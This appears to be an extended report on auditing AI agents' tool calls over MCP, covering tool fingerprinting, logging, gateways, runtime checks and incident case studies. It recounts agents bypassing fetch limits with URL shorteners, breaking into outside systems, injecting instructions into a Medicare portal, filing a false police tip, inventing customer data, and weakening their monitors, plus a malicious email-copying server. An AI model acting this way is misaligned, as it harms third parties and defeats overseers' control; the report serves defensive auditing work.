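One study tested ProbeID, which identifies a tool by its answers to queries, on recorded answers from real tools. The study placed each tool among eight impostors that had the same description but gave altered answers. With at most 12 queries, ProbeID chose the right tool 95.6% of the time, while methods that relied on descriptions did no better than guessing. In every miss, an impostor had given the same answers as the real tool to all the queries. The test left out tools whose impostors were all indistinguishable from them, so the result somewhat overstates ProbeID's accuracy. Checking only whether the answers were identical worked just as well, so an auditor may not need the more elaborate scoring.

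In another test, an agent worked on 16 tasks using servers that the researchers had secretly replaced. It received at least one wrong answer from a tool in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose replacement ProbeID's queries failed to detect. One tool did calculations on a table of numbers specified by name, but the queries used invented names, so both the real tool and its replacement replied that the table did not exist.

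The benchmark counted every task as successful in every version of this test, so its success score did not show when the agent was using wrong numbers. The check took about 500 queries per decision. Checking whether answers matched exactly, using at most 32 queries, protected the agent about as well, with wrong answers in eight tasks. At 32 queries per tool, the example firm would need about 57,000 calls to check all its tools once, and some vendors may charge for them.

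### What changed in the live trial

Chen and colleagues also followed 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers for eleven weeks. They chose reputable servers that needed no login and called only tools that read data. Within 24 hours, the answers from four tools had changed by more than their normal variation. Three of these tools belonged to a weather server, and their answers changed with the weather. The fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers moved further from the stored ones until, by day 55, nothing matched, although the server's version number had stayed the same.

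Three more tools changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions of the tools' servers. Their error messages were worded differently, apparently because the servers used a software library without fixing its exact version. An organisation that pins a local server therefore also needs to keep copies of the server's libraries. In total, seven of the 59 tools changed, with no evidence of malice in any case.

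The trial gives a first idea of how often tools change while their version numbers stay the same, but the sample is small and carefully chosen. Detection also depended heavily on the queries. When the researchers later applied a fixed rule with at most 32 queries per tool, it caught only three of the seven changes. Three of the four it missed were in tools with just one recorded query.

Tools that give variable answers are hard to check because the threshold has to allow for their normal variation, so a small harmful change can go undetected. In the trial, 16 of the 59 tools gave varying answers to the same query before the follow-up began. Small changes are also hard to detect in long answers. When an impostor changed one field in a reply containing 40 records, the score rose by only 0.002.

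Tools that change data are even harder to check, because a test query could do damage and even a harmless change can spoil the comparison. When Chen and colleagues tested a counter that goes up with every call, ProbeID could not match the genuine tool to its own earlier answers. It worked in all 30 trials once they started a fresh copy of the server for each round of queries. A company can set up such copies for its own functions, but would need the vendor to provide one for a remote server.

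ProbeID also cannot detect anything that leaves the answers unchanged, such as a server that returns correct results while sending a copy of the user's data elsewhere. The method is of little use for open-ended tools such as a browser or a command line.

### Dividing the work between software and people

Software can make some decisions alone when the rule is narrow and a false alarm does little harm. Kraishan suggests automatically blocking a new release if the scanner finds a dependency without a fixed version, or code that passes a user's credentials on to another service. The scanner's precision for the credential class is 0.79. For command injection, another program should first trace whether outside input can reach the command, so that people do not have to read five false alarms for every real one.

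Scanner results can also help reviewers decide where to start, and are a better guide than popularity. In Kraishan's data, high-severity findings affected 7.5% of servers in the most popular tenth and 18.6% in the second-least popular tenth, with no steady trend in between. The connection method was more informative than popularity, as 44% of the 308 servers that declared an outdated method had a high-severity finding.

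People still have to judge purpose and context. Code that sends a secret key to an outside address may be logging in to a service or stealing the key, depending on what the tool is for. Even experts can disagree about what counts as a flaw. When Zha and colleagues reported the file-upload chain in a popular browser tool, the vendor first considered the problem outside its security scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

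Reviewers should also check a random sample of the tools that the software passed, because its alarms don't show what it missed. If they find no problems in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed tools have a problem that a reviewer would recognise. At an hour per tool, the sample takes about 300 hours, compared with 1,780 hours for a full review of a catalogue the size of the example firm's.

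## What logs and checks at the moment of the call can show

An auditor who cannot review everything an agent might do can still record what it does and check each call before it goes out. The example firm's tools form 3.17 million ordered pairs, but a single task uses only a few of them. The work of recording and checking therefore grows with the number of calls, not the size of the catalogue. New tools leave the same kind of record as tools the firm has already reviewed.

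### What a trace needs to contain

After something goes wrong, an investigator wants to know who did what, with which tool, and on whose authority. Recording this takes about ten log fields per call.

| Field | Question it answers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and application | Which program made the call? | The application |
| User and credentials | For whom, and with what permissions? | The application and the login system |
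| Tool name and definition hash | Which tool, and was its definition the approved one? | The application or gateway |
| Server version | Which release answered? | The server's own report |
| Endpoint | Where did the call go? | The application or gateway |
| Inputs | What did the agent ask for? | The application or gateway |
| Result | What came back? | The application or gateway |
| Approval | Who allowed the call, and what did they see? | The application |
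| Parent call | Which step led to this one? | Trace identifiers |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | Every system that keeps a log |

A tool's name is not enough to identify it in a log. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools specification, two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the servers may also share a name, so each log entry needs the server's endpoint. The entry also needs a hash of the tool's definition, because the description can change while the name stays the same. MCP definitions have no field for a version or a hash, so the application or gateway has to compute the hash from the text it received.

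Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of twelve fields in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their list also covers the state of the affected system before and after the call, and whether the data came from a trusted source. They consider all twelve easy to record because the program that runs the agent already has them when it makes the call. That seems right for the firm's own systems, but with a vendor's tool the firm knows only the state that the vendor's server reports.

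### One payment, two servers

Suppose Ana, a clerk at the firm, asks an agent to pay invoice 4417. The application starts a trace and records her request. The model picks a tool called "read_invoice" on a document vendor's remote server. The firm's gateway checks that the agent may use this tool, records the endpoint and inputs, and forwards the call. The server returns an amount of €8,400 and the supplier's account number.

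The gateway's record may already lack Ana's name. An MCP request includes the application's name and version but has no standard field for the person using it. If all the firm's agents log in to the vendor with one shared account, the gateway records only that account. An investigator then has to match the gateway's log with the application's log to find Ana.

Next, the model calls "send_payment" on a second vendor's server, with the amount and account number from the invoice. A trace links each call to the step that started it, so it links both calls to Ana's task. The trace doesn't record that the account number in the second call came from the first call's result. The investigator can match the number to the invoice reply only if the firm kept inputs and results.

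The trace also lacks the model's reason for the payment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully from its recorded state, and proposes recording the reasoning as the agent works. This record would help, but it would still be only the model's own account.

The payments server replies with a request for the user to confirm the payment. Ana clicks "yes", and the application repeats the call with her answer attached. The specification requires a new request number for the repeated call, so the gateway's log shows two calls for one payment. The attached answer, "accept", shows what the application sent but not who clicked. Only the application can show whether Ana saw the right account number.

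The payments server then instructs a bank. The firm's trace ends with the reply "payment accepted", unless the vendor shares its own records. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes MCP servers as black boxes and notes that operators can usually see only the application's side. If the payments vendor switched payment processors last week, the firm's log would not show the change.

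### What the standards specify and leave out

MCP gives every call the same form, which makes calls easier to record, but somebody still has to record them. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) is more optimistic, saying that MCP creates an "automatically auditable trail" and that operators know exactly what the agent asked for and received. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes that the specification advises applications to log tool use for audits, but that the call itself has no field for who authorised it or whether anyone can undo it.

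Model Context Protocol's accepted proposal on tracing puts trace identifiers in the request's metadata instead of web headers, so they also reach local servers. However, passing on an identifier does not create a record of the call. The official Ruby development kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, passes the identifiers through unchanged and leaves the recording to the operator. A change to the Python kit by the developer Kludex (2026) records each call on both sides, but only after the user has set up a tracing program.

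The July 2026 revision also removed one aid to auditors and deprecated another. Gateways can no longer use a session number to group an agent's calls to a server, so grouping now depends on trace identifiers. The deprecated aid is MCP's logging feature, through which servers could send log messages to applications. According to the Model Context Protocol's release post, the feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it.

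Most field names in a trace come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share. Its conventions for AI first covered calls to models and now extend to agents, workflows and MCP. They also cover tool calls outside MCP, so a company can record calls to its own functions in the same format. Their overall status was still "Development" as of November 2026, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), so field names may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by August 21.

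A more serious gap for auditors is that the conventions omit message content unless the operator switches it on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* lists privacy and data volume among the reasons. A default trace of Ana's payment may therefore show that the agent called "send_payment" and how long the call took, but not whom it paid. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that even with content switched on, searching across tools is awkward because every tool has its own input format.

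Standards for authority are at an earlier stage. *The Two-Ledger Model* describes an IETF draft in which agents would pass signed tokens to one another, each with a spending limit for the whole chain. The payments server could then check that somebody had authorised up to €10,000. But the draft does not cover tracking the total spent, so another system would have to do that.

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tested how much of a decision an investigator could recover from sample traces in six formats, including MCP's and those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A program looked for seven kinds of information, such as who authorised the action and under which policy. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, equivalent to three to six of the seven. Records of the agent's reasoning were lacking across the formats. The test used only one sample per format,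 written to demonstrate the program, so the results can't be used to rank the vendors. They suggest that a firm should try to reconstruct a few decisions from its own logs before it needs to.

### Gateways and allowlists

Since July 2026, gateways have been able to refuse calls to remote servers by reading only the tool-name header. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* notes that before then, network equipment that could not read message bodies could not distinguish a tool call from a request for the tool list. Servers must reject a request if its header and body do not match.

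A server can also have the application copy chosen inputs into headers. In the specification's example, a database tool exposes the region where a query will run, so a gateway could block queries outside Europe without reading the message body. This won't help much with payments, because the server's developer decides which inputs to expose, and the specification advises against exposing sensitive ones and does not allow numbers with decimals. A gateway will normally still have to read the body to check an account number or an amount such as €84.50.

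The simplest rule for a gateway is an allowlist, which means it permits only the tools on a list. This works well when the number of tools is growing, because a new tool stays blocked until someone adds it. Each entry should include the tool's endpoint, since different tools can have the same name. Listing whole servers instead of individual tools makes the allowlist easier to maintain, but it also permits any tools those servers add later.

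### Pinning and signed definitions

An allowlist of names would still admit a tool whose description someone rewrote overnight. Pinning would suspend the tool until someone approved the new text. Ana is probably the wrong person to approve it, because she wants to pay an invoice and has no reason to study a tool's input format. The firm can send the change to a reviewer and let other tools keep working.

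Pinning shows that a definition changed but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) is an early proposal to add signatures. The tool's provider uses a secret key to sign the whole definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The application checks the signature with the matching public key and asks the user to approve the tool. It asks again if the version number rises or the content changes under the same number.

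A signature stops an impostor from copying the description of a trusted company's tool and claiming to be that company. But it only proves that someone with the key signed the text. A provider that turns dishonest can sign a harmful definition, and so can anyone who steals the key.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes its code to also search the user's documents for financial information, without changing the version number. ETDI's published checks would let this tool through if its definition were also unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that definitions also include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool. The hash would reveal a change in the service's inputs or outputs, but the wallpaper tool could search the documents without such a change.

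The core MCP specification of July 2026, published thirteen months after ETDI, still lists no signature among the fields of a tool definition. The developers of an application and a server can agree on an extension that adds one, as Bhatt and colleagues did in a modified Python kit, but an application that required signatures would have to reject ordinary MCP servers.

| Control | Catches | Misses |
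|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of endpoints and tool names | New tools and unknown servers | Rewritten definitions |
| Gateway rules on inputs | Forbidden values, such as a payment above a limit | Harmful calls within the limits |
| Pinning with renewed approval | Any change to a definition | A definition that was harmful when approved |
| Signed definitions | Impostors, and changes by anyone without the key | Anything the key's holder signs |

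If a vendor changes a remote tool's code but not its definition, none of the four detects the change as long as the agent's calls look the same. The firm would then have to rely on tests of the tool's answers, such as ProbeID.

### Tests of general rules

Rules about types of action can cover tools that nobody has reviewed. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five such rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. A program sorts tools into these types by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", so the rules apply to a new tool immediately. The sorting matched human labels exactly for 47 of 54 tool names.

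They replayed the published records of AgentDojo, in which an agent using GPT-4o had worked on simulated tasks, and counted how often a rule would have raised an alarm. At least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 runs with a successful attack (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 runs without any attack (29.3%). Later work on run-time checks cites the 29.3% figure as a measure of false alarms. With only 123 harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%.

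That rate would be far too high for blocking calls. If a firm had 10,000 agent runs a day and ten were successful attacks, the rules would catch seven and raise about 2,900 false alarms. Reviewing those false alarms at five minutes each would occupy about 30 people. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs people should review, but not for enforcement.

However, this result depends heavily on the test data. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so the user can never approve an action during the run. A rule that requires approval therefore fires on every risky action. In the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's normal work includes moving money.

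Approvals are more common in the records of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents must ask before they change anything. Users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. The rules would presumably raise fewer false alarms on these runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show how many the rules would catch.

Kekatos and colleagues also replayed STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one. The rules flagged the harmful step in 347 of them (71.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the rules' false-alarm rate.

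A more specific rule, which fires only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data, was better at telling harmful payments from harmless ones. Compared with the general rule on moving money, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but it also caught fewer of the successful attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%). In Ana's case, this rule would let the payment through if the firm had paid that account before. The rule needs the account number and the earlier results, which a trace without content would lack.

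A rule also has to fire in time. In AgentDojo, the five rules fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. A gateway that held the call could have stopped it in either case, but someone reading the log an hour later could not have.

### Using a second model as the checker

Rules about actions cannot be used to judge what a text means. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed the 571 labelled agent records in R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and 16.3% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involved leaked private information or bad advice, which a sequence of tool names does not show.

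A language model can read the proposed call in context and reject it if it breaks a written policy. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax*, with 2,970 runs on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks across two models and three agent designs. In the simplest design, the agent acted directly. In the most protected one, the same model planned each step, proposed a call and then checked it against the company's rules. The agent had up to three attempts to pass the check, and if all three failed, its last proposal went ahead anyway.

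Sah and colleagues report that checking intercepted 94.1% of forbidden calls in the shop tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models. The agent completed about 21% of those tasks in both the simplest design and the most protected one, almost always by breaking a rule. It completed only 0.6% without breaking a rule in the most protected design, and none in the simplest.

These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 94.1% leaves out many violations. An audit program found invented data, such as false customer or order numbers, in 93.7% of this model's shop runs across all three designs. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. A checker that reads only text often can't tell an invented number from a real one. Sah and colleagues recommend using ordinary code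 to reject any identifier that does not appear in earlier tool results. The payee rule works similarly, and both cost less to run than having a model check the call.

The checking designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest one. For GPT-OSS-20B in the airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per run to 90,100. The study measured success, interceptions and token use, but not how often the checker rejected calls that the rules allowed. Such rejections may have been common, since interventions in the shop tasks fell from 246 to 154 when the checker for the smaller model, GLM-4-9B, received the written rules. The researchers credit the rules with reducing mistaken rejections.

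Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover after a rejection. But runs with rejections and no other errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or other errors, so most of the failures probably had other causes. Both models were fairly small and failed more than 70% of the tasks even without a checker. A stronger agent might complete far more tasks safely, although its operator would still pay for the extra model calls.

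### When the facts change before the call takes effect

A check can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the call takes effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways to catch this in a database. They used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and changed the data after the agent had read it. Some changes, such as a withdrawn approval, made the operation unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit field, were harmless.

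One guard blocked the write if anything in the system had changed, another if the record's version number had changed, and a third only if a stated safety condition no longer held. All three prevented every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, but that figure depends on how many dangerous changes the researchers included.

The guards differed in how much legitimate work they stopped. Across 1,600 harmless changes, the first guard blocked every operation, the version guard blocked 80%, and the condition guard blocked none. The 80% depends on how many of the changes the researchers made to the record itself, because the version guard blocked every operation after a harmless change to the record and none after a change elsewhere.

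The condition guard can stop only hazards that someone has anticipated. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval, and it let all five through. The version guard stopped three. A firm could use the condition guard for routine operations and the stricter version guard for ones that are hard to undo.

When the guard relied on the version number that the model wrote into its request, 4.9% of writes were unsafe, compared with none when the software supplied the number it had recorded. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. For the same reason, the application rather than the model should fill in the hash, endpoint and time in a trace.

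The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. When researchers told agents only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents retried the unsafe operation in 48.2% of cases. When the notice named the failed condition and gave the current value, the rate fell to 1.6%.

These guards add less than a millisecond, but they need a database that can check a condition and write in one step. The firm can build that into its own functions, but for a vendor's tool it relies on the vendor to accept a condition along with the call. A separate approval system also leaves a gap between the approval check and the write. When someone withdrew permission during that gap, the operation still went ahead, which made 9.1% of all writes in that test unsafe.

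### Calls that leave little or no record

Calls to the firm's own functions and most calls to local servers bypass the gateway, so the application has to record and check them itself. Comparing the application's log with the gateway's is an easy way to find remote calls that also bypassed the gateway, since they appear only in the application's log. Calls from an agent that an employee set up privately may not appear in either log.

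Even a complete log of an agent's browser or command-line calls can show very little of what the agent did. An entry such as "click at position 412, 300" can't be interpreted without a picture of the page at that moment. A single command can run a script that deletes hundreds of files, and a rule that sorts tools by name would either flag every command or miss the deletion. To see what happened, the firm has to run the agent in an environment that records the files, programs and network addresses the script used.

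Trace identifiers help with a server's onward calls even if the vendor doesn't normally share its logs. After an incident, the firm can ask for the entries with a particular identifier, and the vendor can find them without searching through other customers' data. The firm still has to trust the vendor to have recorded everything and to hand over all the matching entries.

Text logs need less storage than one might expect. At about four characters per token, the 90,100 tokens of an average checked airline run take up roughly 360 kilobytes. A firm with 10,000 such runs a day would collect 3.6 gigabytes daily, or about 1.3 terabytes a year, and less if it stored repeated context only once. Screenshots from browser agents would take up much more space.

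Privacy is a harder problem, because the fields needed to explain an incident are often the most sensitive. A full record of Ana's work would include suppliers' bank details and perhaps her colleagues' emails, so the log would be worth stealing. The firm could keep full inputs and results for a month under tight access rules, and after that keep only the tool names, times, approvals and hashes. An investigator could still check whether a disputed document was the one the agent sent, but could no longer find out what else it had sent.

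## What organisations and incidents reveal about real deployments

A company can log calls and pin tools only for the agents and servers it knows about. A few published inventories give some idea of how well companies know their own agents. Incident reports, mostly written by AI developers about their own tests, indicate what goes wrong and how long it takes someone to notice.

### What company inventories count

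Microsoft's customers can look up their MCP servers on several administration pages, but these can show different results. In an example from *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026), one page showed 122 MCP connections in a reader's organisation, while two others showed five MCP servers. A fourth service, meant to find servers from network traffic, was still under development.

The numbers differ because the 122 are connectors available in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, while the five are servers that Microsoft's security software, Defender, had detected and classified. Microsoft turns its own connectors on by default, so the Copilot list can be long even if hardly anyone uses them. Together the two lists contain 122 to 127 entries, depending on how much they overlap, and they can still miss servers that employees have set up in coding assistants on their own laptops.

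Trent recommends merging these lists with the settings files on employees' machines and with records of network traffic, then counting each server once. Even the merged list would have gaps. For example, Microsoft's traffic logs don't show local servers, and they generally show remote ones only on devices where the employer has installed extra software and can decrypt the traffic.

This is one reader's report about one organisation, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch usually is. But Trent's explanation is based on how the products work, so other customers who use the same pages are likely to see similar mismatches.

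The security team at MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, monitored AI use in the browser, but employees were connecting company-approved assistants directly to email, calendars and internal systems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, published in September 2026, the team had no reliable inventory of the MCP servers employees were running and no record of what agents did through them.

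MoonPay then put a gateway from the company Speakeasy between its agents and their servers. The gateway blocks unapproved servers by default and records users, prompts, tool calls and results. It has since covered more than 200 servers, 5,000 connections and 60,000 agent sessions, so the example firm in earlier sections, with its 200 servers, is a realistic size.

Speakeasy and MoonPay co-wrote the article, and Speakeasy is a member of the foundation that published it, so the success story warrants some scepticism. The article doesn't say how many tools MoonPay has reviewed or how many calls still bypass the gateway. "Under governance" seems to mean only that MoonPay can list, record and block those 200 servers. The admission that a regulated company had no inventory is probably more reliable because it is unflattering to MoonPay, although it helps Speakeasy sell its product.

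Both cases are a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask companies whether they keep an inventory. Dean's organisation could truthfully say yes and give either 122 or 5 as its count. MoonPay could truthfully have said that it approved its AI tools even when it couldn't list the servers they connected to. A better question would be what share of last month's tool calls went to servers on the company's list, which a company could answer only by comparing its inventory with its logs.

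### What a registry scan says about companies

*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ox Security, which sells security software, analysed 15,465 MCP servers from three public registries, including the official one. Ox checked 5,095 different hostnames and found that nearly 16%, about 800, led to machines outside the United States. More than 2%, or at least 100, no longer led anywhere, and some of those domains were for sale.

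The abandoned domains matter most to an auditor. Anyone who bought one could run a server at an address that some agents' settings still contain. Storing the approved host lets an auditor detect a server that moves, but here the host would stay the same. The new owner could also copy the old tool definitions, so their hashes would still match. When a server comes back after a long outage, a company should therefore check whether its domain has changed owners before letting agents use it again.

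The location figure is harder to use because a foreign address isn't a security flaw. Whether using the server breaks a rule about data depends on where the company is and what it sends. Ox called its report *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, but a registry scan can't measure governance because it doesn't show which companies use a server or what checks they run.

Ox also tested the "always allow" setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious server asked the agent for access to a harmless file, and the user gave permanent permission. The server then obtained a sensitive file without triggering another permission prompt. Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5, and a newer one might refuse more often. But both requests would look normal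 in a log that recorded only whether a call had permission.

Companies can't rely on marketplaces to vet MCP servers. OX Security reported that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without any review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it. OX has a commercial interest in such findings, but others can easily test them.

### The mail server that copied its users' email

A malicious server reached real users in September 2025. The email company Postmark maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send mail. A developer using the name "phanpak" copied it and published the copy on npm under the server's original name, postmark-mcp.

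The security company Koi, which discovered the fake, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

Most of the controls discussed so far would have missed the change. The new line was in the code, so a hash of the tool's definition would probably have stayed the same. The company's trace of the agent's calls would have shown an ordinary email to the intended recipient. A list of approved network destinations might not have helped either, because the hidden copy could leave through the same mail service as the original. The mail service's own records would show the extra recipient, and Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing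 Emails* advised users to check their email logs.

A reviewer could still have caught it by checking the publisher before installing the package, which didn't come from Postmark. Pinning version 1.0.15 would also have kept the harmless copy in place until someone approved the update, and comparing the two versions would have shown the single new line.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and the malicious version on September 17. That left little time for the normal versions to win users' trust, which Koi presents as their purpose. Koi's automated system flagged the malicious version, and the entry in the vulnerability database appeared on September 26, nine days after the malicious release. A company that waited ten days before installing any update would have seen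 the warning in time. Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, so it suits tools that work well and have no known flaws.

The damage is uncertain. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, counts 1,643 downloads of the package. Koi estimated from download counts that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have been exposed, but people may have downloaded the package without sending mail through it.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies that users had already installed. A company without an inventory could therefore have kept leaking email after the public warning. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman says that such servers don't appear in asset inventories and skip the usual vendor checks. This was true of MoonPay before it installed its gateway, but it isn't true of all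 companies.

### Ordinary web access, unexpected actions

In each of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, an agent with web access did something its developer had not intended. None of the incidents involved a malicious tool.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting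 forms.

A review of the agent's tools would not have prevented this, because submitting a form is normal on the web. A monitor that let the agent read pages but not send anything would have stopped it. Anthropic could instead have added submitting forms to the list of forbidden actions, but such a list protects only against actions its author has thought of, and only if the model obeys it.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the fake murder tip its model had sent to Philadelphia police in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police already had the tip in their records, but the email announcing it had gone to spam. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The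 evidence was in the logs from the start but nobody had looked for it, so better logging would not have shortened the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

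The URL shorteners are the clearest example of what a tool review can miss. A reviewer could have read the fetch tool's definition, tested its limits and found they worked, without thinking of an outside service that gets around them. If the limits restrict which sites the agent may visit, a company can treat every redirect as a new request, as David and colleagues do in their monitor.

OpenAI's incident in Australia was more serious. An internal agent, running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then found a way to make Medicare's public statistics portal carry out instructions sent through the reporting page, which needed no account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the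 Australian parliament.

Public accounts of the damage have become clearer over time. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had written files to a government server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI said in an email to the agency, later made public, that the agent had created a small test file and read it back. The agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

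Reviewing the agent's tools or destinations would probably not have prevented the breach. A public statistics portal is an obvious source for research on medical spending, and a cautious administrator might well have approved it. The harm came from what the agent sent there, which a log of destinations alone would not show. A monitor would have had to read each request and distinguish instructions to the server from ordinary queries.

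The breach took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12 while reviewing past training and test runs. OpenAI began that review after another of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI did not email the Australian agency until September 10, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next day. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

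### Looking for incidents in old logs

Anthropic reported that in July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

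The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

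The original search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic did not know that those tests had been online. A company that searches only the logs of its known agents will also miss agents that employees set up on their own.

Anthropic used a model for the second pass because one person, at five minutes per transcript, would need about 430 working years to read all 9.2 million. It is less clear how many incidents it missed. The model found all four known cases, but this is a weak test because a search that detects only half of such incidents would find all four one time in sixteen. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same partner. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

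| Incident | Route | Would a tool review have shown the problem? | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Local MCP server | Yes, if it covered the publisher or the new code | Security company | 9 days at most |
| False police tip | Form on a public website | No | Anthropic, in its logs | 72 days |
| Medicare portal | Public web interface | No | OpenAI, in its logs | 54 days at most |
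| January test at Anthropic | Accidental internet access | No, but a test of the network would have | Anthropic, while gathering files | About 7 months |

The fake mail server was discovered fastest, perhaps because anyone could download and inspect it. The main evidence of the other three incidents was in private logs. The receiving organisations were little help in detecting the police tip or the Australian breach, since a spam filter caught the notice of the tip and the Australian agency learned of the breach from OpenAI. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, people familiar with the investigation told iTnews (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*) that OpenAI noticed about a week late, after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted.

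These delays are a reason to keep detailed logs for longer than a month. If the example firm kept full inputs and results for only a month, as the previous section suggested for privacy reasons, it would have deleted the text of a false tip well before day 72. The firm could keep the content of calls that change something, such as form submissions and payments, for a year and delete the rest sooner. It would then be storing some of the most sensitive data longest, so few people should have access to it.

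### What these incidents say about ordinary companies

Most of these agents were working under unusual conditions. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for this test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%, and it can't be assumed to hold for agents doing routine work such as paying invoices.

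The other incidents don't provide a usable rate. Dividing Anthropic's four break-ins by 481 million transcripts would be misleading, because the first pass found no sign of internet access in about 98% of those transcripts. The Medicare breach was found in a review of billions of runs, most of which may never have visited a government website.

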